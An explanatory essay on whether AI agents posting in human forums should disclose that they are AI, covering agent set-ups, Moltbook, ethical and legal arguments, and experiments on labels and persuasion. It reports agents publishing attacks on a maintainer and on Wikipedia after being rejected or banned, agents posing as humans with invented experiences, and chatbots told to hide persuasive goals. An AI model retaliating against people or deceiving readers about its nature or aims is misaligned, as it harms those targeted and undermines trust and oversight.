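# Whether AI agents should disclose themselves in human forums, and how disclosure can be enforced

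## What does it mean for an agent to disclose itself?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. In communities that people set up for one another, agents now post comments, edit encyclopedia articles and send code to software projects, sometimes with an AI label and sometimes under a human name. Disclosure means letting other participants know that an AI runs an account, or whom the AI acts for.

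Arguments about disclosure tend to confuse four things: an agent that posts by itself, a person who writes with AI help, the person behind an agent, and the text itself. Knowing about one may reveal little about the others. For instance, a detector that correctly flags a paragraph as machine-written cannot show whether a person chose to post it.

### What forums assume about their members

A human forum is an online place where people post under accounts, strangers read and answer them, and members check much of what is posted. Examples include discussion boards (such as Reddit), wikis, comment threads under news articles, and open-source projects, where volunteers called maintainers review code that outsiders send in. The customs of these places are based on the assumption that a person is behind each account.

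Forums have relied on people having limited time. Sending a change to an open-source project once meant joining a mailing list, learning the local culture and formatting the code correctly. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published by the code-hosting company GitHub in February 2026, describes this effort as an imperfect filter that shut some people out but meant most contributions came from someone who had engaged with the project. A contributor can now generate a proposed change in seconds, but reviewing it takes the maintainer as much work as before. In GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, one maintainer asks how much time to spend on something that the sender spent no time on. Agents also need no rest. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled agents to visit a site every 20 minutes, and each agent ran about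 400 sessions in a week.

Readers also consider how many people seem to hold an opinion. If nine accounts in a thread recommend the same product, a newcomer assumes that nine people recommend it. Long before language models, people exploited this by running extra accounts by hand. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) trace the terms for this in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. A "sockpuppet" is a fake identity, usually under manual control, and a "sybil" is one actor who controls many fake identities. Software makes this kind of deception easier. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, claimed to have 1.5 million of them. According to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), security researchers found that roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, an average of about 88 agents each.

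Someone also has to answer for a post. Members can question a person, remind them of what they wrote last month and eventually ban them, and a banned person may lose a reputation that took years to build. But an agent's account may matter very little to its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. A ban also doesn't switch the agent off. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, an agent that Wikipedia's editors had barred from creating articles went on to publish angry blog posts about the ban.

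### How an agent takes part

OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs agents on the operator's own computer, is a good example of how agents get into forums. The process takes five steps.

1. The operator picks a language model. This can be a commercial model that the program reaches over the internet or a small one on the same machine, and the operator can swap models later.
2. The operator adopts or rewrites a standing instruction file, SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's character and limits in plain English. OpenClaw inserts this text into the prompt at every call to the model, as *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) documents.
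3. The operator gives the agent tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and "skills", text files that explain how to do a particular job or use a particular site. The model writes out the action it has selected and the program executes it.
4. The agent gets an account. On Moltbook one automated request is enough to register, after which a human confirms the agent by email and with a post on X, as Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues describe in *Form Without Function* (2026).
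5. A scheduler called the heartbeat starts the agent at intervals, by default every 30 minutes in most set-ups. Documentation from OpenClaw gives the standard prompt, which tells the model to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code and the program discards it.

The cycle repeats whether or not the operator is watching. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a maintainer of the matplotlib software library after he rejected its code. Its anonymous operator later described the routine in a statement that appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find scientific software projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes, answer comments and set its own reminders for these tasks. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something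 like "you respond, dont ask me".

An operator who rarely supervises an agent can still have a great deal of influence over it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens a Moltbook agent to a programmable persona, because human-written files specify its beliefs, tone and rules for posting, with varying strictness. The form of an instruction also matters. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's own instruction files with what the agents did next. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, but general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. An operator who wants an agent to identify itself should probably include that as an explicit step in its instructions.

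A social bot is a social platform account run wholly or partly by software, with or without a language model, so an agent with a forum account counts as one. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) surveyed an earlier, simpler generation. The first bots did little except post automatically and in volume. A team at Texas A&M University caught thousands in 2011 by creating accounts that posted gibberish and seeing who followed them. Later bots filled their profiles with material from the web, timed their posts to a human daily rhythm and searched for keywords so that they could reply fittingly to popular discussions. Many bots were harmless news feeds or customer-service responders, but Ferrara and colleagues worried that others could make it falsely appear that many people endorsed a claim.

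Whoever writes a script decides in advance what will trigger a post and roughly what the post will contain, but an agent's operator does not have to decide either of these. The agent can read an objection, look something up and reply to that objection in a thread the operator has never seen.

### Where on the scale a rule starts

Suppose someone on a home-repair board asks about a boiler that keeps cutting out and gets this reply: "Mine did that last winter. It was the pressure sensor. Forty pounds and half an hour's work." The reply could have been produced in at least four ways.

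| Position on the scale | How the reply came about | What a person did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | A script pastes it under every thread that mentions the boiler's brand | Nothing; the author wrote the text weeks earlier |
| Autonomous agent | On a scheduled run, the agent finds the thread, writes the reply and posts it | Nothing; the operator may read it later or never |
| Agent with approval | The agent finds the thread and drafts the reply | The operator read the draft and clicked "post" |
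| AI-assisted writing | A boiler owner writes notes in Polish and a model turns them into English | The owner found the thread, supplied the facts and posted the reply |

AI-assisted writing is text that a person posts as their own after drafting or editing it with AI. A rule that bots must identify themselves covers the first two rows but leaves the third open to argument, since the operator can truthfully say that a human posted the reply. A rule that users must disclose any use of AI covers the last three rows but misses the script, which only pastes words that its author wrote. It also puts the same label on the Polish speaker with a real boiler as on the autonomous agent. Moderators should choose a rule based on what they want to protect. Human approval helps a little against a flood of posts, because it slows the agent down to the speed of a person clicking. It does nothing to keep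 testimony honest when a reply begins "Mine did that last winter" and nobody involved owns the boiler.

PPC Land (2026) reported that in March 2026 Reddit announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, and left each community to set its own rules on AI-assisted writing. Because the label applies to the whole account, a volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores could receive it even though they type every comment by hand.

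*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels defined by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (An "operator" in this sense steers the work at every turn, which is nearly the opposite of what MJ Rathbun's operator did.) The paper's argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, is more useful for forums. A very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. So a well-written post is no evidence of how closely anyone supervised it, and whoever runs an agent can change its level of autonomy by changing a setting, while the account name stays the same.

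Outsiders have trouble telling how autonomously an agent is acting. Li tried to infer this on Moltbook from the timing of posts, reasoning that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals and one prompted by a human does not. For each of 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. The ratio was below 0.5 for 15.3% of the accounts, which Li reads as autonomous, and above 1.0 for 54.8%, which Li reads as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

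The first reading is safer than the second. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can also post irregularly because someone mentioned it, because the site limited its requests or because the operator's laptop shut down, and that an agent that checks the site on schedule may post nothing. Li's 15.3% therefore looks more like a lower bound on autonomy than an estimate of it. Even close study of a single case may not establish whether an agent acted on its own. The maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked had the operator's statement and the agent's public record, and still put the probability that the agent had acted on its own at only 75%.

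### What, when and to whom

The MJ Rathbun case also shows why asking whether an agent disclosed itself is too coarse. The agent identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which is disclosure of nature, or telling people that the account is an AI. Nobody outside knew who ran it, because that would have required disclosure of principal, or telling people on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator also rotated between models from different companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. A maintainer deciding how much effort to spend on a reply mostly needs to know the agent's nature, while one who has been harmed needs to know its principal. The model's name is mainly useful to moderators or researchers who want to trace a fault across many accounts.

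A disclosure can also be false because a human is posing as an AI. Moltbook's exposed database let humans post as any agent on the site, so even there the claim "I am an AI" needed checking.

Who benefits from disclosure depends partly on when it happens. A notice on the profile covers everything the account posts, but only readers who look will see it. A notice on each post is harder to miss but gets tedious. Disclosure on first contact suits private messages better than public threads, where new readers keep arriving for years. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) favour having conversational AI disclose itself when asked, partly because this lets people enjoy role-play until they want a straight answer. This approach suits forums less well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who started threads on Moltbook never returned to them, and an agent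 that behaves this way on a human forum will not be there to answer.

Disclosure may be meant for readers, moderators or machines. Moderators might need an operator's contact details, which ordinary readers do not. Machines need something they can check automatically, and few agents provide it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that websites could use to recognise their requests. Six used identifying text like that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Even then, only the website receives the signature, so readers see an ordinary comment unless the forum adds a visible label.

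### Who could enforce it

Pressure can fall on the provider of the model or agent, on the operator, on the platform, or on the readers and moderators. (The EU AI Act has its own narrower definitions of "provider" and "deployer".)

Providers can train a model to admit that it is an AI, or build a label into the product. Gausen and colleagues prefer training because the behaviour stays with the model when another business builds on it, whereas that business could leave off a label. Few providers seem to have made disclosure a default. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents, though they recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents. A provider also sees only its own part of the operation, and it sees even less when the operator rotates models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

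Only the operator knows everything worth disclosing, including whether anyone read the post before it went out. Staufer and colleagues report that makers of business agents generally leave the duty of disclosure to the customer who deploys them. This works when the customer is an identifiable company, but it works badly when the operator is an anonymous hobbyist or someone whose purpose depends on the agent passing as human.

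Platforms control the accounts, so they can require registration, attach labels, demand proof that a person is present and suspend whoever refuses. They also hold login and timing records that nobody else has. But they cannot observe whether a person approved a draft before it was posted.

Readers and moderators have the text, the account's history and their own judgement, which is becoming less reliable. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes placing undisclosed agents in live group chats as ordinary teammates, and argues that once agents reproduce the cues people rely on, those cues stop revealing who is human. Moderators can still ask, report, set local rules or decline a contribution. For example, a maintainer may close a proposed change without finding out who or what wrote it.

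## Should agents have to say that they are AI?

Proposals for a duty to disclose predate today's AI agents. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) based one on Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh argues that designers should build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and that these systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. He admits that the 1865 act restricted cars more than safety required, but thinks the public had a right to a warning while it got used to them.

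In 2017, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called in the *New York Times* for a rule that an AI must disclose that it is not human (cited in Lamo and Calo, *Regulating Bot Speech*, 2019). Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) would require an autonomous agent to identify itself only when someone asks, but with a cryptographic token, a piece of data that software can check. The token would contain a product identifier and, for agents that learn, a fingerprint of their ownership and training history.

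The philosopher Daniel Dennett went furthest in a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He wanted to outlaw both making "counterfeit people" and passing them along, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the watermarks that would expose them. Marcus's *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* renewed the call in 2026 and also proposed stopping chatbots from using the first person.

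Walsh and Etzioni ask only that an agent disclose that it is an AI, while the Stanford token partly discloses whom the agent acts for. In a public thread, Walsh's rule would in practice mean a label on the account or on each post.

### The case for a duty

The argument from deception and consent goes like this:

1. Members of a human forum reasonably assume that a person runs an unlabelled account.
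2. They rely on that assumption when they decide whether to reply, what to reveal and whose advice to follow.
3. It is wrong to knowingly leave people with a false belief that affects their decisions when correcting it would be easy.
4. So an agent's operator should make sure that members know it is an AI.

*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) offers two tests for whether a false belief matters. Under the intention test, it matters if the person needs a true belief for their choice to match what they intend. Somebody who boards a train to Cambridge believing it goes to Oxford has not done what they meant to do. Under the materiality test, which comes from a 2015 British court ruling on medical consent, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, it matters if a reasonable person in that position would take the truth into account. Marchegiani applies both tests to a user who is patient with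 a help-desk chatbot because they think it is a human employee whose feelings they might hurt. Worse cases can occur on forums, where a member might spend an hour consoling an AI agent that posed as a person whose marriage had ended.

The materiality test may justify requiring too many disclosures. A reasonable reader might also like to know that a poster is fifteen, or drunk, and forums don't make members declare either. The best answer is probably that members already allow for these possibilities, but do not yet allow for the poster being an AI. That answer will get weaker as people come to expect agents. Another answer is that AI should meet a higher standard than people do, as *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) argues. An agent may have no intention to deceive, but this makes little difference. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023)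 points out that a system can be deceptive by systematically inducing false beliefs. In any case, the duty falls on the operator, who does have intentions.

Consent is harder to arrange in a forum than in a clinic. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) would require explicit consent to every level of human-like behaviour, through a dialogue with the user rather than a clause in a user agreement. An agent can't hold that dialogue with everyone who might read a thread, but the community could consent on its members' behalf. When researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts in a live debating forum, members objected to the lack of informed consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) suggests that future research rules may need to include consulting the community as well as protecting individuals.

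A separate argument concerns how far readers should trust what they read:

1. Readers can't check most of what strangers tell them, so they judge it partly by what the source is likely to know and want.
2. Language models go wrong in different places from people, and for different reasons.
3. A reader who takes an agent for a person will therefore make the wrong checks.
4. So readers need to know which of the two they are reading.

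*Something AI Should Tell You* (Fisher, 2024) develops this argument most fully. People who bluff usually have a motive, such as impressing their audience, and readers can sometimes spot it. A model that invents a reference has no such motive, so a reader would do better to look the reference up. Fisher admits that few lay readers know which checks to make, but expects them to learn from experience, much as people learn to read one another without a theory of the mind. She also thinks the case is somewhat weaker for text than for images, because text was never a mechanical recording of anything.

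The strength of this argument depends on how models err, which changes over time. Fisher's example of invented references dates from 2024, and an agent that can search the web has less need to invent them. But an agent with a better model still owns no boiler, so "Mine did that last winter" would still be false. By the same reasoning, the Polish boiler owner who used a model to translate their notes should not need a warning label, since the facts are the owner's. Fisher's proposal to label synthetic content would cover both the agent's post and the owner's.

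Undisclosed agents also affect how people read everyone else's posts. Dennett thought the damage to human trust would be enormous even if people learned reliable ways to expose AIs posing as people. Fisher, following the philosopher Regina Rini, argues that readers who suspect everything will reject true posts along with false ones, which lets dishonest people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Some readers at Daily Nous saw a tension here, because Dennett had long held that a system counts as having beliefs to the extent that treating it that way helps predict what it does. One commenter replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. The duty to disclose doesn't depend on whether an AI has a mind, because members who take an agent for a human being are mistaken either way.

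The argument from attention and votes is closer to what moderators complain about:

1. Members answer strangers, and treat votes and the number of voices as evidence, because they assume that each contribution costs a person some time and that each person counts once.
2. One operator can run many agents, each of which costs very little to keep posting.
3. Undisclosed agents therefore use up time that members meant for people, and make opinions look more common than they are.
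4. So agents should disclose that they are AI.

People in working communities already reason this way. In April 2026, on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C where an agent had been posting, Juan Casanova listed things that people assume about human correspondents without noticing, including that they have limited time and energy and can't discard their identity. Rowat (2026), replying to Casanova, quoted another member who said that reading machine-written text without a warning felt like "a lie by omission".

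However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Lamo and Calo observe that many harms from bots happen at scale, and that labelled bots can still pad a politician's following or flood a discussion. Readers can see that a comment has 212 upvotes but not who cast them, so labelling the voters' accounts makes no difference unless the forum leaves agents' votes out of the count. If one operator runs fifty labelled agents that praise the same product, readers may still take them for fifty separate sources. Readers would need to know that the agents share an operator, which a shared pseudonym would show without revealing the operator's name.

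The last argument is about having someone to answer for a post:

1. When a post does harm, people should be able to question whoever is responsible and, if necessary, sanction them.
2. A ban or a reproach does little to an agent, and only the operator can make amends or change its instructions.
3. Nobody can find the operator without knowing that the account is an agent and having some link from the agent to the operator.
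4. So agents should disclose their nature, and someone should hold a record of their principal.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link to a human principal "thin identity" and argues that courts can't assess negligence without it, because they must first identify the AI that acted and tie it to whoever sent it. The paper compares this with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Forums manage with many anonymous human members, but a ban hurts those members more than it hurts an operator, who can register another agent the same afternoon. This seems enough to justify keeping a record of who operates each agent, which moderators or the platform can consult when something goes wrong, but not printing the operator's name beside every post.

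### Free speech and anonymity

The most developed objections come from American free-speech law. In 2018 a bill in the California legislature would have required all social bots to identify themselves, whatever their purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, urged the bill's author to withdraw it. EFF (2018) argued that what a bot posts is often a person's speech, processed through a program, and that the First Amendment protects it. Courts also look hard at laws that make people say things they otherwise wouldn't, because a forced statement changes the message. In some cases it ruins the message, and EFF's examples include poetry bots and a satirical bot that picks arguments with people who can't resist arguing. Lamo and Calo add @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts magical realist storylines, whose readers may enjoy not knowing whether a person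 writes them.

In a later post, EFF said it did not oppose labels as such, but wanted legislators to explain why it matters in each case that a bot is speaking. In its view, a law should target a harm that can justify a government mandate, such as manipulating an election, and believing that a bot is human is not enough by itself.

Lamo and Calo show that a disclosure law is hard to draft. If it covers all bots, it restricts harmless speech without a government interest to justify doing so. If it covers only bots that sell things or campaign, it fits the harm better but singles out speech by its subject. The government then has to defend it as compelled speech rather than as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking, like a limit on the volume of a concert. Lamo and Calo still prefer the narrower law. They expect rules for commercial bots to be the easiest to justify, since American regulators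 already require influencers to disclose that a company pays them, and courts give commercial speech less protection.

All this limits what a legislature can demand, but it limits forums much less, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not moderators who require a label. The poet can post somewhere else. EFF's point about harm also doesn't show that undisclosed agents are innocent, since lying to a friend can be wrong even though no sensible legislature would punish it. EFF's response to the California bill fits this reading. When the state narrowed the bill to bots that try to influence sales or votes, EFF called the result a victory.

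Lamo and Calo also worry, more convincingly, that once every bot has a label, anyone can filter bots out, including a foreign government that dislikes what they publish about it. Many forum members would welcome such a filter, but if the law required labels everywhere, censors could use it too. This is a good reason to leave much of the decision about labeling to individual communities.

Enforcement can also take away the anonymity of people who have no bot. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps posting eccentric criticisms of a local politician. The politician reports it as an undisclosed bot, and a prosecutor can investigate only by looking for whoever is behind it. If a person is behind it, they must come forward to prove it and lose their anonymity, though they broke no rule. EFF's Gillula argued more broadly, in Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb*,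 that a government that could easily tell which accounts were bots would need to know where, when and how people made every post.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* names some of those who would suffer, including journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence. It accepts that labelling an account as a bot doesn't alone reveal anyone's identity. The danger arises when a human labelled as a bot wants the label removed. Lamo and Calo would solve this with a way to show that an account is human without showing which human it is. No such method existed when they wrote, and personhood credentials are an attempt to provide one. A forum without them can still place the burden of proof on the accuser, and can act against flooding or spam without asking who anyone is. Lamo and Calo also suggest penalties for false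 reports.

Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous too. Suppose someone in a police state runs an agent that collects and posts reports of arrests. An AI label may drive away some readers, but disclosure of principal could put the operator in prison. A confidential record would protect them only partly, because databases leak, as Moltbook's did. Lamo and Calo describe a procedure that American courts use for similar conflicts in defamation cases. Under the *Dendrite* standard, which originated in New Jersey, a plaintiff who wants to unmask an anonymous speaker must notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the harm on both sides. A forum could adopt a similar procedure, passing complaints to an operator through a sealed contact address and unsealing it only when somebody had shown serious harm.

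So the anonymity objection is a strong argument against naming operators in public, but it does little to weaken the duty to disclose that an agent is an AI, provided that forums handle denials carefully.

### Merit, assistance and worn-out labels

Another objection is that an argument is as good as its premises and reasoning, whoever or whatever produced it, and labels invite readers to skip the reasoning. The Knight essay notes that a bot label may reduce the impact of the speech it is attached to, and that supporters of labels hope it will. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* similarly reports that people value AI output less and regard those who use it as less competent, which gives users a strong incentive not to disclose it. Marchegiani cites an experiment in which sales fell by about 80% when customers knew that they were talking to a chatbot,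 and takes the drop as a sign that the information was material. A critic could reply that the customers turned down the same product at the same price out of prejudice.

This objection is strongest where readers can check everything for themselves, as with a short mathematical proof. But most forum posts are at least partly testimony, and nobody can assess "this drug made my headaches worse" on its merits alone. Readers also have to decide whether to read a post before they can judge its reasoning, and a maintainer with forty proposed changes to review can't spend an hour on each one to be fair. They also have to decide whether to reply. Some people argue online to change a particular person's mind, and they would stop if they knew that no person was listening. Something is lost when readers dismiss a correct answer because of its label, but I don't think hiding the label from people who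 would want it is a fair way to avoid that loss.

The burden on people who depend on AI to write is more serious, because a careless rule would affect them first. EFF and the Knight essay both give the example of people who dictate their posts. A law that defines a bot simply as automation would cover their software, and a detector that looks for normal typing and mouse movements may flag their accounts. Any rule that covers all AI use would cause a similar problem for second-language writers. A compulsory label would also, in effect, make some members disclose a disability.

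The best reply is to exempt AI-assisted writing and apply the duty only to accounts that act on their own. The Knight essay offers a reasonable starting definition of a bot account, as one where software generates or posts a substantial majority of the content without direct user input. Operators could try to exploit this definition by approving two hundred drafts an hour, so a forum should also ask whether a person supplied the facts and chose to join that conversation. Someone with a speech impairment who tells an agent "say that the second treatment worked for me" would pass this test, while an operator who clicks "post" on an invented story about a boiler would fail it. Some cases in between will stay difficult, but the objection only narrows the duty.

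Labels may also become less informative. Gausen and colleagues note that people get used to on-screen indicators and stop noticing them. And if most members draft with AI, readers will learn almost nothing from a notice that a post "contains AI". Walsh accepted that society might repeal a red flag law once AI became normal, as Britain repealed its own in 1896.

A label that means "no person wrote this" stays useful for longer, but only while most agents carry it. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, 300 of them agents, and two-thirds of the agents label themselves. That leaves 800 unlabelled accounts, of which 100, or 12.5%, are agents. If 900 of the accounts are agents and two-thirds still label themselves, 300 of the 400 unlabelled accounts are agents, or 75%. Operators are no less honest than before, but a reader who assumes that an unlabelled account is human will now usually be wrong.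 It then makes more sense to label the people. Walsh considered this reversal for roads, where human drivers might one day need the special plates, and Stanford HAI imagined "fully human" service as a mark of luxury. The objection therefore limits how long the duty is useful in places that agents come to dominate, but it is not a reason to drop the duty in forums where people are still the majority.

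### Four rules in a medical support forum

An operator with no product to sell might run an agent on a forum for people recovering from thyroid surgery, where it answers questions accurately, using hospital guidance. A member writes that their lips are tingling four days after the operation. The agent replies that this can be a sign of low calcium, which is common after thyroid surgery, and that they should ring their surgical team now. This advice is right, so the argument for disclosure can't depend on the agent making mistakes.

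| Rule | What happens at two in the morning | Main weakness in this forum |
|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | The member sees an AI label with the advice | The member may discount good advice |
| Disclose when asked | The member sees ordinary advice and can ask who wrote it | A frightened person is unlikely to ask |
| Disclose when the stakes are high | The member sees a label, if the agent judges the question correctly | Somebody has to sort the questions |
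| Keep agents out | The member waits for a person to answer | The answer may come too late |

Disclosure on demand suits role-play, but nobody in this forum has agreed to role-play. *Who are you?* notes that people by default believe that others are who they claim to be, and Gausen and colleagues concede that their approach can't directly help users who never think to ask. Under their definition, an agent must answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is human, but questions about a role or persona don't count as identity queries. The question a patient is most likely to ask, "Did you have the operation too?", might well be excluded as a question about a persona.

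A rule that requires disclosure only when the stakes are high would be hard to apply in a medical forum. *Who are you?* (2026), which deals with agents that imitate a particular person, recommends disclosure in general and would allow undisclosed impersonation only in narrow, low-stakes cases. But a question about which scarf hides a scar seems harmless until the next message mentions that the scar is hot and weeping. The agent would then have to reveal itself halfway through a conversation, just when the member most needs to trust it. The operator would also decide which questions are serious, and may prefer not to disclose. If the forum decided instead, its safe choice would be to treat every question as serious, so agents would always have to disclose.

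A forum may have good reason to ban agents even if it loses some useful answers. People join a support group partly for the company of others who have been through the same thing, and members may reasonably want a place that offers only that, whether or not agents give good advice. But an operator who would ignore a labelling rule will also ignore a ban, so a ban mainly removes the agents that would have disclosed themselves. A separate section for agents' answers would keep more of their benefit than a ban would.

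The hardest case for any disclosure rule is an AI crisis counsellor that works only if people think it is human. Stanford HAI raises this case and leaves it open. Such a counsellor could save a life. But if its help depends on that false belief, the belief is about as material as it could be, and a member who discovers the truth may doubt every kind reply they have had on the forum. An exception might be defensible if members had agreed to it beforehand, but operators shouldn't be able to grant themselves one.

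For the thyroid forum, "always disclose" is the best default, and the community can exclude agents if it prefers. Labels can still have unwanted effects. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion*, knowing that a chatbot is artificial can make people, especially socially anxious ones, trust it more and tell it more about themselves. The forum should also have a separate rule against invented experiences, because an agent that writes "I had the same on day four and I was fine" is making a false claim even with "AI" beside its name.

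## Does disclosure change how people respond?

A patient in the thyroid forum might discount good advice because it is labelled as coming from an AI. The effect of a label depends on what researchers measure. Telling people that an argument comes from an AI has barely changed how much it persuades them, but disclosure has often made people trust the sender less and be less willing to cooperate or buy. The most informative experiments keep the words or behaviour the same and change only the label.

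### Games and sales calls in 2019

Two experiments published in 2019 found that bots were less effective when they were disclosed as bots. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by cheating. Each person played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot running a learning algorithm. About half of them received false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot.

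People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots did best when people thought the bots were human. Correctly labeling them as bots cut cooperation with them by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but these players behaved much like those who had seen only the label.

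The fall in sales that Marchegiani cites comes from a field experiment by Luo and colleagues, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). More than 6,200 customers received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but it also gives customers less chance to decide whether to have the conversation.

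### Labels and persuasion

Later experiments with language models tested whether labeling an argument as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

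The AI label made almost no difference. Results with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.73 to 1.96. The human label did about one point better than the AI label, which could easily be chance. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the small differences weren't due to people ignoring the labels. But the experiment was designed to detect differences of three points or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

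*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same with live conversation. The researchers had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. The bot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. However, 98–99% of participants in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to feeds, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

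Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point. Of the people who weren't told who wrote the message, 39% thought it was a human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. A label would therefore have told many of them something new, yet labelled messages were just as persuasive. But the messages were factual arguments about policies on which few people had strong views. Readers can weigh such an argument without knowing who wrote it, but they can't do the same with a personal claim such as "Mine did that last winter". Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could matter more if AI moves towards personal, human-like appeals. Forum posts often make such appeals, so the null result may not extend to them.

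Other research seems to contradict these findings, partly because it measures how persuasive people think an argument is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds. An AI label might even help an argument from the other side. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the messenger was an AI.

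### Hiding an aim is different from hiding an AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Attitudes in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The study can't separate the effects of the different parts of this notice, so some of the reduction may have come from learning that the bot had been told to hide its goal.

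Warnings about a bot's behaviour don't always work this well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI notice changed none of the perceptions the researchers measured. A warning about flattery lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), but had limited effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

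The largest field experiment on covert persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), also concerns hidden aims. It assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

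Velez and colleagues hid the chatbot's persuasive intent, but everyone in this experiment knew they were using an AI, so the result can't show what happens when an agent poses as a person. The tenfold gap also doesn't measure the effect of hiding the intent, because the two groups received very different amounts of argument. About 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.06 standard deviations among them, which is still small. But an agent on a forum can search for threads where people are already arguing about its subject, rather than wait for it to come up.

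### Group discussions

Few experiments have compared labelled and unlabelled agents in anything like a forum. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether health care should use AI, and a bot called Alex raised arguments nobody had mentioned. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, Alex appeared as a moderator or as an ordinary participant, with or without an AI label.

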